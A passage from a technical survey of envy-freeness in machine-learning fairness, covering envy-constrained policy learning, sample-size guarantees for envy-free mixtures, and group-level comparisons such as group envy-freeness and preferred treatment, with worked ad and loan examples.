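Relaxed versions of the test lose this advantage because they depend on the size of the envy. Do and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.05 in their experiments. With the nursing ad, Cleo's envy of 0.6 is far too high to pass, but if she used a scale 20 times smaller, it would be 0.03 and she would pass. Their average-envy score has the same problem. *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* (2026), which deals with scarce goods, makes the dependence explicit. It bounds envy for values rescaled to lie between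 0 and 1, and these bounds must be multiplied by a person's scale to convert them to that person's original units.

Counting the users who have any envy avoids the difficulty, but then a trivial preference counts as much as Cleo's 0.6. Putting everyone on a common scale from 0 to 1 is probably the best compromise, though it assumes that each user's full range matters equally.

### Envy constraints in policy learning

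One could simply add envy-freeness as a constraint when training a policy. This seems to be rare for outcomes that users don't compete for, even in the work of 2025 and 2026. (There is more on scarce goods, where, for example, *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning* (2025) maximizes welfare subject to envy-freeness in expectation.)

*Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) uses the term "envy-free fairness" for a different criterion, which requires the average outcome under a policy to differ by at most α between groups. Its method, FairPol, learns policies from records of past decisions and can enforce this criterion. The criterion is an approximate form of equal user utility, and it does not test whether anyone would prefer somebody else's decision. The outcome may not be the users' utility, either. In the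 paper's lending example, it is the lender's profit, so the criterion would require the bank to earn about as much on average from women as from men.

Recent work on treatment rules mostly continues in this direction. *FairITR* (2026) describes a method that optimizes a treatment rule's value together with a measure of disparity. The method achieved higher value and lower disparity than FairPol on two of three datasets. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) combines equal treatment of sensitive groups with equal outcomes for them. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) applies the "first do no harm" approach to installing scrubbers that reduce pollution, with particular attention to the effect on poorer people.

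A *contextual bandit* learns by trial and error. It sees a person's characteristics, chooses an action and observes the reward of that action only. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies how to maximize reward under individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances of each action. The best policy under this constraint has to randomize for people near the boundary between two actions, which loses some reward. The constraint limits envy only between similar people.

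In reinforcement learning, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trains several agents to maximize a shared measure of welfare. A parameter α moves the measure from the sum of the agents' rewards to the reward of the worst-off agent. Neither extreme rules out envy. In the cluster example, maximizing the sum selects nursing for the cluster, and Cleo envies Ana by 0.6. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off person selects teaching, which gives everyone at least 0.4, but Cleo still envies Ana by 0.1.

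*Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Gafni and Markovetzki, 2025) is the closest recent work to an envy constraint for non-rival outcomes. In its model, users all have the same preferences and use the system one after another, once per round. Each option's reward changes between rounds but stays fixed within a round, like the quality of a restaurant's dish of the day. Early users in a round have to try untested options, and later users benefit from what the system has learned.

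Suppose a system assigns one of two options to each of two users in turn, and each option's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The system gives the first user option 1. If the reward is at least 1/2, it gives the second user the same option, and otherwise it gives them option 2. The first user gets 1/2 on average and the second gets 5/8, for the highest possible total of 1 1/8. To prevent any envy, the system would have to give both users the same option every time. Both would then get 1/2 on average, so the second user would lose and the first would gain nothing, which is levelling down again.

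Ben-Porat and colleagues measure envy as the largest gap between two users' accumulated rewards. If users arrive in random order each round, nobody is worse off in expectation, so envy measured by expected utility would be zero. Accumulated rewards still differ by chance, and the gap typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds. In the example, its standard deviation is √(T/12) after T rounds. After 1,000 rounds that is about 9, which is small compared with the roughly 560 each user has collected. If the same user always came first, the expected gap after 1,000 rounds would be 125.

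If the system can influence the order in which users arrive, for instance with push notifications, it can get users who are ahead to tend to arrive earlier. The expected gap then stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. Another algorithm caps the gap directly by trying option 2 only if no possible result could push the gap above a chosen limit C. With C = 1, the total reward is at least 1 + 1/16 per round, so the system keeps at least half of the gain from sharing information. This is proved only for two users and two options with uniformly distributed rewards. For larger C, the researchers conjecture a total of at least 1 + 1/8 − 1/(16C) per round, which their simulations support.

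## Does envy-freeness on a sample carry over to new people?

A site can check for envy only among people whose preferences it knows, but it also has to choose ads for people who arrive later. Balcan and Noothigattu ask whether a policy that causes no envy in a sample will cause little envy in the population the sample came from. They find that this depends on how the site chooses the policy. If the site finds an envy-free assignment for the sample and then extends it to newcomers, it may need a sample whose size grows exponentially with the number of features it records about each person. It needs far fewer people if it considers only a limited family of simple policies from the start.

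### The learning problem

In this model each person x is a list of q features, such as age or years of experience, and the population is a probability distribution P over such people. The site draws n people x₁, …, xₙ at random from P. It knows the utility function of everyone in the sample, and it knows the loss ℓ(x, y) from giving outcome y to person x, also on a scale from 0 to 1. It then looks for the policy h that minimizes

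Σ ℓ(xᵢ, h(xᵢ)) subject to u(xᵢ, h(xᵢ)) ≥ u(xᵢ, h(xⱼ)) for all i and j,

where ℓ(xᵢ, h(xᵢ)) is the expected loss if h is random.

If the site can set each sampled person's probabilities freely, minimizing the loss under the envy constraints is a linear program, because the losses and the constraints are weighted sums of those probabilities. With 1,000 people and 10 ads, the program has 10,000 unknown probabilities and 999,000 envy constraints.

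No sample can guarantee a complete absence of envy in the population, since it may have missed some rare kind of person. Balcan and Noothigattu therefore allow two tolerances. A policy h is *(α, β)-envy-free* if

Pr[u(x, h(x)) < u(x, h(x′)) − β] ≤ α,

where x and x′ are two people drawn independently from P. In words, if we pick two people at random, the chance that the first envies the second by more than β is at most α.

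For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each represent a third of the population, and the site shows them the engineering, nursing and teaching ads as before. The only envy is Cleo's envy of Ana, which is 0.1. If we draw two people at random, the probability that the first is a Cleo and the second is an Ana is 1/9. The policy is therefore (1/9, 0)-envy-free and also (0, 0.1)-envy-free.

### How much randomness can save

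Balcan and Noothigattu want to allow random policies, which makes the theory harder. They justify this with an example of two people and three ads, shown here with one of the utilities set to 0.1:

| | Ad 1 | Ad 2 | Ad 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss from showing it to person 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Value to person 1** | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Loss from showing it to person 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Value to person 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

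The site's total loss is 0 if it shows ad 1 to person 1 and ad 3 to person 2. But person 1 gets nothing from ad 1 and values ad 3 at 0.1, so person 1 envies person 2. Every other non-random assignment has a loss of at least 1.

A random policy can show person 1 the first ad nine times in ten and the second ad once in ten. That mixture is worth 0.1 to person 1, which is just enough to remove the envy, and the total loss is 0.1. If person 1 valued ad 3 at 0.001 instead, the loss would be 0.001 with randomness and still 1 without it, so the ratio of the loss without randomness to the loss with it has no upper limit.

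Person 1's envy is small, but a site that can't randomize has to remove it with a large and expensive change. Randomness lets the site pay in proportion to the envy. (The ratio makes this sound more dramatic than it is. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so randomness can never save more than 1 per person.)

### Copying the most similar person

Solving the linear program gives the site outcomes only for the people in the sample. The obvious way to serve a newcomer is to copy the outcome of the most similar person in the sample. If Dora visits the site and her features are closest to Ben's, she sees the nursing ad.

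This works if similar people have similar tastes. Let d(x, x′) be a distance between people, and suppose that for every outcome y

|u(x, y) − u(x′, y)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

so that L limits how quickly tastes change as features change. If Dora is within β/(2L) of Ben, the two of them differ by at most β/2 in how much they value any outcome. Ben envies nobody in the sample. Dora may value the nursing ad up to β/2 less than Ben does, and somebody else's ad up to β/2 more, so her envy is at most β. This holds even for her envy of other newcomers, because they also have outcomes copied from people in the sample.

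The copied policy is therefore (α, β)-envy-free if all but a share α of the population has someone in the sample within β/(2L). Ensuring this can require a very large sample. Suppose all q features run from 0 to 1. Balcan and Noothigattu divide the feature space into cubes small enough that any two people in the same cube are within β/(2L) of each other, and keep sampling until they have someone from every cube that holds a non-negligible share of the population. The cubes need sides of β/(2L√q). With ten features, L = 1 and β = 0.1, there are 64¹⁰ cubes, or about 10¹⁸. An eleventh feature multiplies that by about 100. Real people don't spread out evenly over all combinations of features, so a site might need a far smaller sample, but it has no guarantee of this.

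### Why a cleverer rule doesn't help

Copying is a crude rule, but Balcan and Noothigattu prove that every other way of extending an assignment can fail too, even with a sample of 4^q/2 people. They divide the space of features into 4^q cubes with sides of 1/4, and put the whole population at the centres of these cubes, with equal numbers at each. There are two outcomes. A coin toss for each cube decides which of them the people at its centre prefer. (Unlike with a loan, people disagree about which outcome is the good one.)

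People at the centre of a cube value their favourite outcome at L/8 and the other at 0. The value of the favourite falls steadily to 0 at the edge of the cube, so tastes never change at a rate above L. But knowing the preferences in one cube doesn't help predict those in the next.

Now the site samples half of the centres and gives everyone there their favourite outcome, so nobody in the sample envies anybody. It can only guess what the other half want. If it gives them all outcome 1, about half of them, or a quarter of the population, wanted outcome 0. About half of the sampled people, another quarter of the population, have outcome 0. If we pick two people at random, the first therefore envies the second by L/8 about 1/16 of the time. Dividing the unsampled people between the two outcomes doesn't reduce this.

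Balcan and Noothigattu account for the randomness of the coin tosses and conclude that, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−4^q/100) − exp(−4^q/200), at least 1/25 of pairs are envious. With ten features, at least 4% of pairs would almost certainly be envious even with a sample of 524,288 people.

The argument depends on the sample being half of the population, so it doesn't quite show, as they conclude, that any extension rule needs an exponentially large sample. If the site sampled only 1% of the centres and gave everyone else outcome 1, hardly anybody would have outcome 0 for others to envy, and only about 0.25% of pairs would be envious. But showing all newcomers the same thing makes the sample pointless. If the site instead gave each outcome to half of the newcomers, about a quarter of pairs would be envious. In this population, then, a site with a small sample can avoid envy only by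 treating nearly all newcomers alike.

### Choosing from simple policies

Extending the assignment to new people fails because the site can pick any assignment for the sample, even one with no pattern. The alternative is to look for an envy-free policy only among those that apply a simple rule to people's features. How well this works depends on how flexible the family of rules is.

The *Natarajan dimension* measures this flexibility for deterministic rules, which give each person a single outcome. The family *shatters* a set of people if we can pick two different outcomes for each person so that, whichever of the two we then choose for each, some rule in the family gives everyone in the set their chosen outcome. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set the family can shatter. When there are only two possible outcomes, it equals the VC dimension, the standard measure of flexibility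 in learning theory.

Suppose each rule in a family shows the nursing ad to people with fewer than t years of experience and the engineering ad to everyone else, for some value of t. A single person can get either ad, depending on t. But if two people have different amounts of experience, no rule in the family can show engineering to the less experienced one and nursing to the other. The family can't shatter any pair, so its dimension is 1.

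A more useful family gives every outcome y a list of weights w_y, one for each of the q features, and assigns each person x the outcome with the highest score w_y · x. This family's dimension is at most q times the number of outcomes. Balcan and Noothigattu note that decision trees and several other common families also have low dimension.

There is no comparable measure for policies that assign probabilities, so they build random policies from these simple rules. A mixture consists of m rules g₁, …, gₘ and probabilities η₁, …, ηₘ that sum to 1. For each person, it picks rule gₖ with probability ηₖ and applies it.

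Let d now stand for the Natarajan dimension of the family and |Y| for the number of outcomes. Choose a margin of error γ and a probability of failure δ. The site then needs a number of independently drawn pairs of people of the order of

(1/γ²) · [d·m² · log(d·m·|Y| · log(m·|Y|/γ) / γ) + log(1/δ)].

With that many pairs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. *Every* mixture that is (α, β)-envy-free on the sampled pairs is (α + 7γ, β + 4γ)-envy-free in the population. (The theorem as printed ends in log(1/γ), but the proof uses log(1/δ).)

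The guarantee has to cover every mixture because the site chooses its policy after looking at the sample. If the site picks a policy for its low envy among the sampled people, that policy may well produce more envy among others.

The required sample grows roughly in proportion to d, so for the linear rules an eleventh feature adds about 10%, whereas it multiplied the number of cubes by about 100. The theorem also does not use a distance between people. This is an advantage because Balcan and Noothigattu proposed envy-freeness partly to avoid individual fairness's requirement to define which people are similar.

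Balcan and Noothigattu call the required sample "small", but it is small only compared with an exponential one. For linear rules with ten features and ten outcomes, d could be as high as 100. With five rules in the mixture and γ = 0.01, the formula gives about 380 million pairs, before multiplying by a constant they don't specify. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the sample must grow, but much less useful for deciding how many people a site should survey.

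### How the proof works

The proof starts with a family that contains only finitely many policies. Under any one of them, each sampled pair either has envy above β or doesn't, so estimating the share of envious pairs is like estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. The chance that the true share exceeds the sample's share by γ or more is at most exp(−2nγ²). With |H| policies, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most |H| times as large. To keep it below δ, the site needs

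n ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / (2γ²).

With γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 84,000 pairs for a million policies and only about 119,000 for a billion. The pairs have to be independent, like the coin tosses, so no person can appear in two of them, and n pairs require 2n people.

There are infinitely many mixtures, because their weights and probabilities can vary continuously. The next step is to find a finite set of mixtures, called a cover, that comes close to all of them. Balcan and Noothigattu round the mixing probabilities to multiples of γ/m. To make the number of rules finite, they imagine a second sample of N people and keep one rule for each way the family of rules can assign outcomes to it. A family of dimension d can do this in at most N^d · |Y|^(2d) ways, which for large N is far fewer than the |Y|^N ways possible without restriction. If N is large enough, two rules that agree on the whole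 second sample also agree on all but a share γ/m of the population. For every mixture, the cover therefore contains one that gives almost the same probabilities to almost everyone.

The 7γ term is the sum of three errors. Moving from a mixture to its stand-in can affect up to a 4γ fraction of the sampled pairs, the finite result adds γ, and moving back to the original mixture in the population adds 2γ. Each of the two moves can also change a person's envy by up to 2γ, which gives the 4γ term. The finite selection is exponentially large, but the site never has to construct it, and only the logarithm of its size matters.

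### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem limits the share of envious pairs, but not how the envy is spread among people. With α = 0.01, one person in a hundred could envy everybody else. Alternatively, everybody could envy one person in a hundred. In a population of a million, each person would then envy about 10,000 others, and nobody would be free of envy in the original sense. There is also no limit on how large the envy is in the pairs that exceed β. People with unusual tastes may be the most likely to end up in those pairs. (A check for particular groups needs enough people from each one. In *When Personalization Harms* (2022), for example, the margin of error for a group depends on the size of that group's own sample.)

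Newcomers must also come from the same population as the sample. If the site surveyed job seekers in one country and then opened in another, the theorem would no longer apply.

Finally, restricting the site to simple rules can raise its loss. The linear family above always contains an envy-free policy, because it includes showing everybody the same ad. But it may not include showing everybody their favourite ad, or anything close to that.

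### Training an envy-free mixture

Balcan and Noothigattu left open how to find a good mixture in the first version of their paper. The version they published in 2019 gives a method for linear rules.

The problem is hard because a linear rule picks a single outcome for each person. A small change to its weights usually changes nobody's outcome, but occasionally switches someone from one outcome to another, so an optimizer has no useful gradient to follow. The method also has to find m rules and m probabilities that work well together.

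It first fixes provisional probabilities, which for five rules are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. They shrink this quickly so that the rules differ, since consecutive rules might come out identical if the probabilities were small.

The method then learns the rules one at a time. When it gets to rule gₖ, it leaves the earlier rules alone and tries to minimize

Σ ℓ(xᵢ, gₖ(xᵢ)) + λ · Σ max(Eᵢⱼ, 0),

where the first sum is over people and the second is over ordered pairs of different people. Eᵢⱼ is the amount by which person i prefers person j's outcomes to their own, under the first k rules and the provisional probabilities. The number λ sets the price of envy. Negative values of Eᵢⱼ count as zero, so one person's contentment can't make up for another's envy, as it can in Viviano and Bradic's measure. Because envy carries a price but isn't forbidden, the trained policy may leave some envy even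 in the training sample.

To get around the sudden switches, the method replaces each loss and utility with a *convex* bound, a bowl-shaped function that standard software can minimize. For the loss, the bound is

ℓ(x, g(x)) ≤ max over y of [ℓ(x, y) + w_y · x − w_b · x],

where b is the outcome with the lowest loss for person x. This is true because g(x) has the highest score of all the outcomes, so subtracting b's score from it can't give a negative number. Making the right-hand side small means raising b's score above the others, with a larger margin over outcomes that have a higher loss. Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, use the same idea.

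The bounds for the envy terms favour giving each person the outcome they value most and giving everyone else the outcome that person values least. The method can therefore level down, reducing Cleo's envy of Ana by showing Ana an ad that Cleo dislikes. In the objective, only the penalty for Ana's own envy protects her.

Once it has all m rules, the method discards the provisional probabilities and finds better ones by solving another linear program. The problem is linear because, with the rules fixed, everyone's loss and utility are weighted sums of the probabilities. This step takes very little of the total computing time, but it reduced both loss and envy in Balcan and Noothigattu's experiments.

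The method may not find the best mixture, because it never revises an earlier rule and it minimizes bounds instead of the real quantities. It may also become slow for large samples, because the number of ordered pairs grows from 9,900 for 100 people to about 100 million for 10,000.

### The experiment

Balcan and Noothigattu tested the method on artificial data, because standard datasets don't include both features and utilities for the people in them. They used ten features, ten outcomes, five rules per mixture and λ = 10, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

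In each run, they first generated a hidden mixture of five random linear rules. They set a person's loss for an outcome to zero if any of the five rules would have assigned that person the outcome, and otherwise to a random number between 0 and 1. They then used a linear program to find utilities that made the hidden mixture envy-free. The best possible policy therefore had no loss and no envy. They trained the method on 75% of the people and tested it on the rest.

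With 100 people in the training set, at least 94.6% of training pairs had envy of at most 0.05, and at least 93.9% of test pairs had envy of at most 0.1. Because the threshold for test pairs is twice as high, these figures don't show how much envy increased for new people. Balcan and Noothigattu also measured average loss and average envy, and the gap in both between training and test people shrank as the training set grew.

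This is much better than the theorem guarantees for so few people. But the data were very favourable to the method. The hidden policy was a mixture of five linear rules, which is exactly what the method fits. One policy also gave zero loss without any envy, so the experiment doesn't measure how much loss the envy constraint adds when the interests of the decision-maker and the users conflict.

One peer reviewer of Balcan and Noothigattu's paper found the empirical design "too contrived" and would have preferred data that didn't start from a chosen envy-free policy. Another pointed out that the paper compared its method only with the optimum and random assignment. An easy comparison to add would be the policy that gives everyone the single outcome with the lowest average loss. That policy causes no envy, so a trained mixture is worth using only if its loss is clearly lower.

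### Later tests and related theory

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with real people's preferences. The closest work is a 2021 study by Do and colleagues on Last.fm and MovieLens, but they didn't train a recommender to avoid envy. Their recommenders also had some data on every user, so the results don't cover new users.

*A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) gives a likely reason for the gap: past records rarely show how people would have reacted to recommendations they never saw. These reactions would be easier to learn with a small catalogue, because researchers could ask a few thousand people to rate every item.

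Frauen and colleagues provide a generalization guarantee and a test on real data, but both are for their criterion of similar average outcomes between groups, not for envy.

Other work keeps the people fixed and studies new items. In *Honor Among Bandits* (2024), items arrive one at a time, and an algorithm learns how much each person values each type while keeping the allocation envy-free in expectation. Some people can still get lucky, but with high probability nobody's total envy after τ items exceeds √τ · log T, where T is the total number of items. By the end, the limit on envy per item is small if T is large. *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning* proves that no algorithm can reliably maintain envy-freeness in expectation and also keep its total loss of welfare below the order of T^(2/3)/log T. These guarantees don't extend to a person who joins later.

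In *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) study whether fairness in general carries over from a sample, for classifiers with and without randomness. PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to a random choice among classifiers, and they depend on how far the learned probabilities of choosing each classifier move from ones fixed in advance. Such bounds might suit envy-freeness better than bounds that count the rules in a mixture, since the best envy-free policy often has to be random.

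## What changes when envy is measured between groups?

Envy-freeness between individuals is too strict for loans. Every applicant wants a loan, so a bank that approves some people and rejects others always creates envy. It can avoid this only by giving everyone the same chance of approval. Several researchers therefore compare groups instead of individuals, but they differ about what one group might envy in another, so the same bank can pass one version of the test and fail another.

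| What group G compares | Question for a bank | G doesn't envy G′ if |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes** | Would women, on average, prefer the decisions that men received? | E[u(x, h(x))] ≥ E[u(x, h(x′))] |
| **Classifiers** | Would women, on average, do better if the bank used the men's classifier on them? | E[u(x, h_G(x))] ≥ E[u(x, h_G′(x))] |
| **Membership** | Would any woman do better as a man, if she could also change how she behaves? | V(t, G) ≥ V(t, G′) for every t |

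Here x and x′ are random members of groups G and G′ respectively, and h_G is the classifier the bank uses for G. V(t, G) is the highest expected payoff that a person with private circumstances t can get as a member of G by adjusting their behaviour to the algorithm.

### Envying another group's outcomes

*Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* (Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, 2020) proposed the first version, called group envy-freeness. Suppose Ana and Cleo form one group, with the engineering and teaching ads, and Ben forms the other, with the nursing ad. Ana and Cleo value their own ads at 0.75 on average and Ben's at 0.15. Ben values his own ad at 0.8 and theirs at 0.35 on average, so neither group envies the other.

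The designer can choose any groups, including overlapping ones, and can require envy-freeness in one direction only. A bank might require that people who would repay don't envy people who would default, without requiring the reverse.

Hossain and colleagues also define *group equitability*, the group version of equal user utility. The job site narrowly fails it because the two groups' average utilities are 0.75 and 0.8.

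Both criteria average utilities across people, so group envy-freeness, unlike the individual test, depends on how each person's utility is scaled. Hossain and colleagues accept this, arguing that utility in machine learning often means money or the chance of getting the preferred outcome. They also rescale each person's utilities to sum to 1 over all outcomes. Rescaling this way is reasonable for loans but odd for ads. Someone who likes only one ad out of ten values it at 1, while someone who likes nine of them equally values each at 1/9, so choosy people dominate the average.

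### Parity as a special case

When everyone wants the same decision, group envy-freeness reduces to statistical parity. If each applicant gets a utility of 1 from a loan and 0 from a rejection, a woman's expected utility from the decision of a randomly chosen man is the men's approval rate. Women therefore don't envy men if and only if their own approval rate is at least as high. The same holds for men, so neither group envies the other only when the two rates are equal, as statistical parity requires.

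The same argument yields the other two standard criteria. Limiting the groups to women and men who would repay gives equal opportunity. Adding the same two conditions for people who would default gives equalized odds. Group equitability leads to the same equations directly.

For loans, then, the criterion adds nothing to parity. The two differ when people want different things. In the earlier student housing example, giving everyone what they want violates parity because 30% of local students don't want a room. But if a student's utility is 1 for getting what they want and 0 otherwise, each group values its own outcomes at 1 and the other group's at 0.7, so there is no group envy.

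### Why a site can't add fairness afterwards

Hardt and colleagues showed that a bank can make an unfair classifier satisfy equalized odds without retraining it, by randomly mixing the classifier's decisions with their opposites and with blanket approvals or rejections. The bank needs only each person's group, decision and true outcome.

Hossain and colleagues prove that nothing similar works in general for many outcomes if the site doesn't know people's utilities. Suppose men see the engineering ad 40% of the time and the nursing ad 60% of the time. The site can be certain that women don't envy men only if *every* woman sees the same 40/60 mixture. If it shows Cleo the engineering ad only 30% of the time, she may care only about seeing that ad, while all the other women are indifferent between the two ads. Women as a group would then envy men, because the men's mixture would make Cleo better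 off and no woman worse off.

To rule out envy in both directions, the site must give everybody the same mixture of ads. For group equitability, it must choose every ad with equal probability for every person. The bank doesn't have this problem because it already knows what its applicants want. The theorem doesn't rule out corrections that use utilities, so in practice a site should collect some evidence of preferences before trying to correct anything.

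### How many people, and at what cost?

A classifier without group envy in a sample may still cause envy in the population. For mixtures of linear rules, Hossain and colleagues show that the site needs a number of sampled pairs of people of the order of

(1/ε²) · [ln(K/δ) + |Y|³ · q · ln(|Y| · q/ε)],

where K is the number of pairs of groups, |Y| is the number of outcomes, q is the number of features, ε is the margin of error and δ is the probability of failure. The guarantee covers every pair of groups at once, whereas Balcan and Noothigattu's theorem for individuals covers only most pairs of people.

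Since K appears only inside a logarithm, the required sample grows slowly as groups are added. With five ads, 14 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's constants give about 390,000 sampled pairs for 12 pairs of groups and 970,000 for a million pairs of groups. Both are far below the roughly 6 billion that the linear rules require in any case.

Low envy between small groups is harder to guarantee than ε suggests, because ε applies to an average over all sampled pairs, including pairs that don't compare the two groups in question. With four equal groups, only one random pair in 16 has its first member in G and its second in G′. An error of 0.1 in the overall average could therefore mean an error of about 1.6 in group envy, which is uninformative because group envy can't exceed 1. A useful guarantee needs a much smaller ε, and ε must shrink further as the groups get smaller.

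Hossain and colleagues also study how badly minimizing loss can conflict with fairness. Suppose one group wants the engineering ad, an equally large group wants the nursing ad, and the site loses 1 whenever it shows someone the ad they want. To minimize its loss, the site shows everyone the ad they don't want. Its loss is then zero, but each group envies the other by 1, the maximum. With g groups split evenly between the two preferences, about g²/2 ordered pairs of groups have maximal envy.

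Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the first and second groups that see the ad they want. The first group sees the engineering ad with frequency p₁ and the second sees it with frequency 1 − p₂, so the first group does not envy the second only if p₁ ≥ 1 − p₂. At least half of all users must then see the ad they want, and the average loss rises from 0 to at least 1/2. A similar example gives the same increase for group equitability.

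These examples are extreme, because the site loses exactly what its users gain. They show that neither low loss nor fairness guarantees the other, but they don't show how much the two usually conflict.

### The simulation

To get a more typical figure, Hossain and colleagues simulated a site with five ads. Each person had 14 random features, and the person's utility and the site's loss from each ad were random weighted sums of those features. The researchers split people into four equal groups by the first feature, adapted Balcan and Noothigattu's training method to penalize envy between groups, and averaged the results over 40 runs.

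Penalizing group envy reduced it by at least about half compared with plain loss minimization. Penalizing unequal group utilities reduced that inequality by at least about 30%. A third method, which rewarded total utility, did very well on both measures but had significantly higher loss.

The results in Hossain and colleagues' paper hardly support the claim in its introduction that group envy-freeness is much less demanding than individual envy-freeness. A classifier trained against individual envy did somewhat better on both kinds of envy and somewhat worse on loss, and Hossain and colleagues call the difference small. Training against group envy was much faster, which was its clearest advantage.

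The groups also differed systematically in only one of 14 features, so their average tastes must have been fairly similar. A harder test would use groups whose tastes differ more.

### Borrowing another group's classifier

Three years earlier, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, had proposed the second kind of comparison. They let a bank use a separate classifier for each group. Write B_G(h) for the share of group G that classifier h would approve. *Preferred treatment* requires that

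B_G(h_G) ≥ B_G(h_G′) for all groups G and G′,

so no group would get more approvals by applying as members of another group. A bank with one classifier for everybody passes automatically, however unequal its approval rates.

*Preferred impact* requires every group to get at least as many approvals from the bank's classifier as it would from one that satisfies parity. It compares each group's results under the two classifiers instead of comparing groups with one another. The idea comes from bargaining theory, where the parity classifier would be the fallback if the two sides can't agree.

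Zafar and colleagues illustrate both criteria using an example with 300 men, 100 of whom deserve the good decision, and 300 women, 200 of whom do. One feature predicts well for women and a different one for men.

| | Accuracy | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best single classifier** | 0.83 | 0% | 67% |
| **Best single classifier with parity** | 0.72 | 22% | 22% |
| **Separate classifiers** | 1.00 | 33% | 67% |

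The separate classifiers satisfy preferred treatment, because each group would get fewer approvals from the other's classifier. They also satisfy preferred impact, because both groups' approval rates exceed the 22% baseline. They would not satisfy it if the baseline were a parity classifier that approved half of each group, because only 33% of men are approved.

Zafar and colleagues then used three real datasets: COMPAS, on whether defendants reoffend; Adult, on whether people earn over $50,000; and records of police stops in New York. Separate classifiers without any fairness constraint violated preferred treatment on all three. Correcting the violations reduced accuracy very little, while imposing parity reduced it a lot. On COMPAS, the parity classifier was close to random guessing. Preferred impact was also more accurate than parity on every dataset, especially the police stops, but imposing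 preferred treatment and preferred impact together was slightly less accurate than parity on Adult.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to parity, because the parity classifier couldn't use race or sex when making decisions and the others could. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) shows that, for predictions such as salaries, the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity without access to a person's group relies on an estimate of the group from other features. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the ban on using group membership and not from parity itself.

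Classifiers can satisfy preferred treatment with little loss of accuracy, partly because it is a weak condition. On artificial data, the unconstrained classifiers approved 16% of one group and 85% of the other. The second group's classifier would have approved 20% of the first group, which violated preferred treatment. The corrected classifiers approved 20% and 84%, and accuracy stayed at 0.87. But if everyone wants approval, the first group still envies the second group's outcomes by 0.64.

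Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, apply the idea to medical and other predictions, where people want accuracy. They train *decoupled* classifiers, each on only one group's data. Every group must do at least as well with its own classifier as with any other group's, and at least as well as with a single model for everyone. On five datasets, their main method produced no statistically significant violations of these conditions in test data. However, *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) found that simple decoupled classifiers couldn't beat the ordinary model on one set of medical images.

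### A classifier that rejects outsiders

Hossain and colleagues point out a loophole in the classifier comparison. Suppose a bank's classifier for women rejects all of them, and its classifier for men approves all men but rejects any applicant it identifies as a woman from other features, such as employment history. Both classifiers would reject women, so women don't envy men under preferred treatment. In the outcome comparison, they envy men by 1.

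Envy of outcomes is also easier to check in this case, because an auditor needs only the decisions. Swapping classifiers requires access to the classifiers themselves, which companies often keep private.

The best reply is to add a minimum for each group. Preferred impact does this. If the parity classifier would approve half of each group, a bank that rejects every woman fails, however the men's classifier would treat their applications. Ustun and colleagues' comparison with a single model also sets a minimum, but for accuracy rather than approvals. Their training method helps too, because it fits the men's classifier only to men, so recognizing women would not improve its fit to the training data.

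I don't think that closes the loophole completely.

A bank could set the baseline with a parity classifier that rejects nearly everybody, and then the minimum would protect nobody. A classifier trained only on men might also reject women by accident, for instance because few men in the data had taken career breaks. The reply works only if someone other than the bank sets the baseline and checks the training.

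Even so, swapping classifiers is sometimes the only comparison that makes sense. A patient wants an accurate diagnosis of her own illness, so somebody else's diagnosis is no use to her. The test for recommenders by Do and colleagues also swaps policies rather than outcomes.

### What averages hide

A group can be content on average while some of its members strongly envy others. For example, if a bank approves applicants from each group at the same rate, rejected applicants still envy approved ones.

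The same can happen with ads. Suppose one group consists of Cleo and two people with Ana's tastes, and Ben is in the other group. The site shows Cleo the nursing ad, the two people with Ana's tastes the engineering ad, and Ben the teaching ad. Members of the first group value their own ads at 0.63 on average and Ben's at 0.53, so the group has no group envy. But Cleo values her own ad at 0.1 and Ben's at 0.6. Her envy of 0.5 disappears in the average because the other two prefer their own ad to Ben's, which counts as negative envy.

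Setting each person's negative envy to zero before averaging would give an average of 0.17 and reveal the problem. But it would also bring back the original difficulty with loans, because any bank that approved some people in one group and rejected some in the other would fail. The group criterion is usable for loans because one person's negative envy can cancel another's positive envy.

Smaller groups are a partial remedy. Ustun and colleagues found that classifiers split by sex alone could leave envy among finer groups defined by sex, immigration status and marital status, so they test the finest groups available. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) describes a sleep apnea screening model in which adding age and sex reduced overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised error from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men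 under 30.

Comparisons between groups also miss envy within them. Divol and Gaucher prove that their optimal predictor can reverse the order of two candidates from the same group, so that the one with the higher expected salary gets the lower prediction. That candidate has reason to envy the other, but a test that only compares groups can't detect it.

### Envying membership itself

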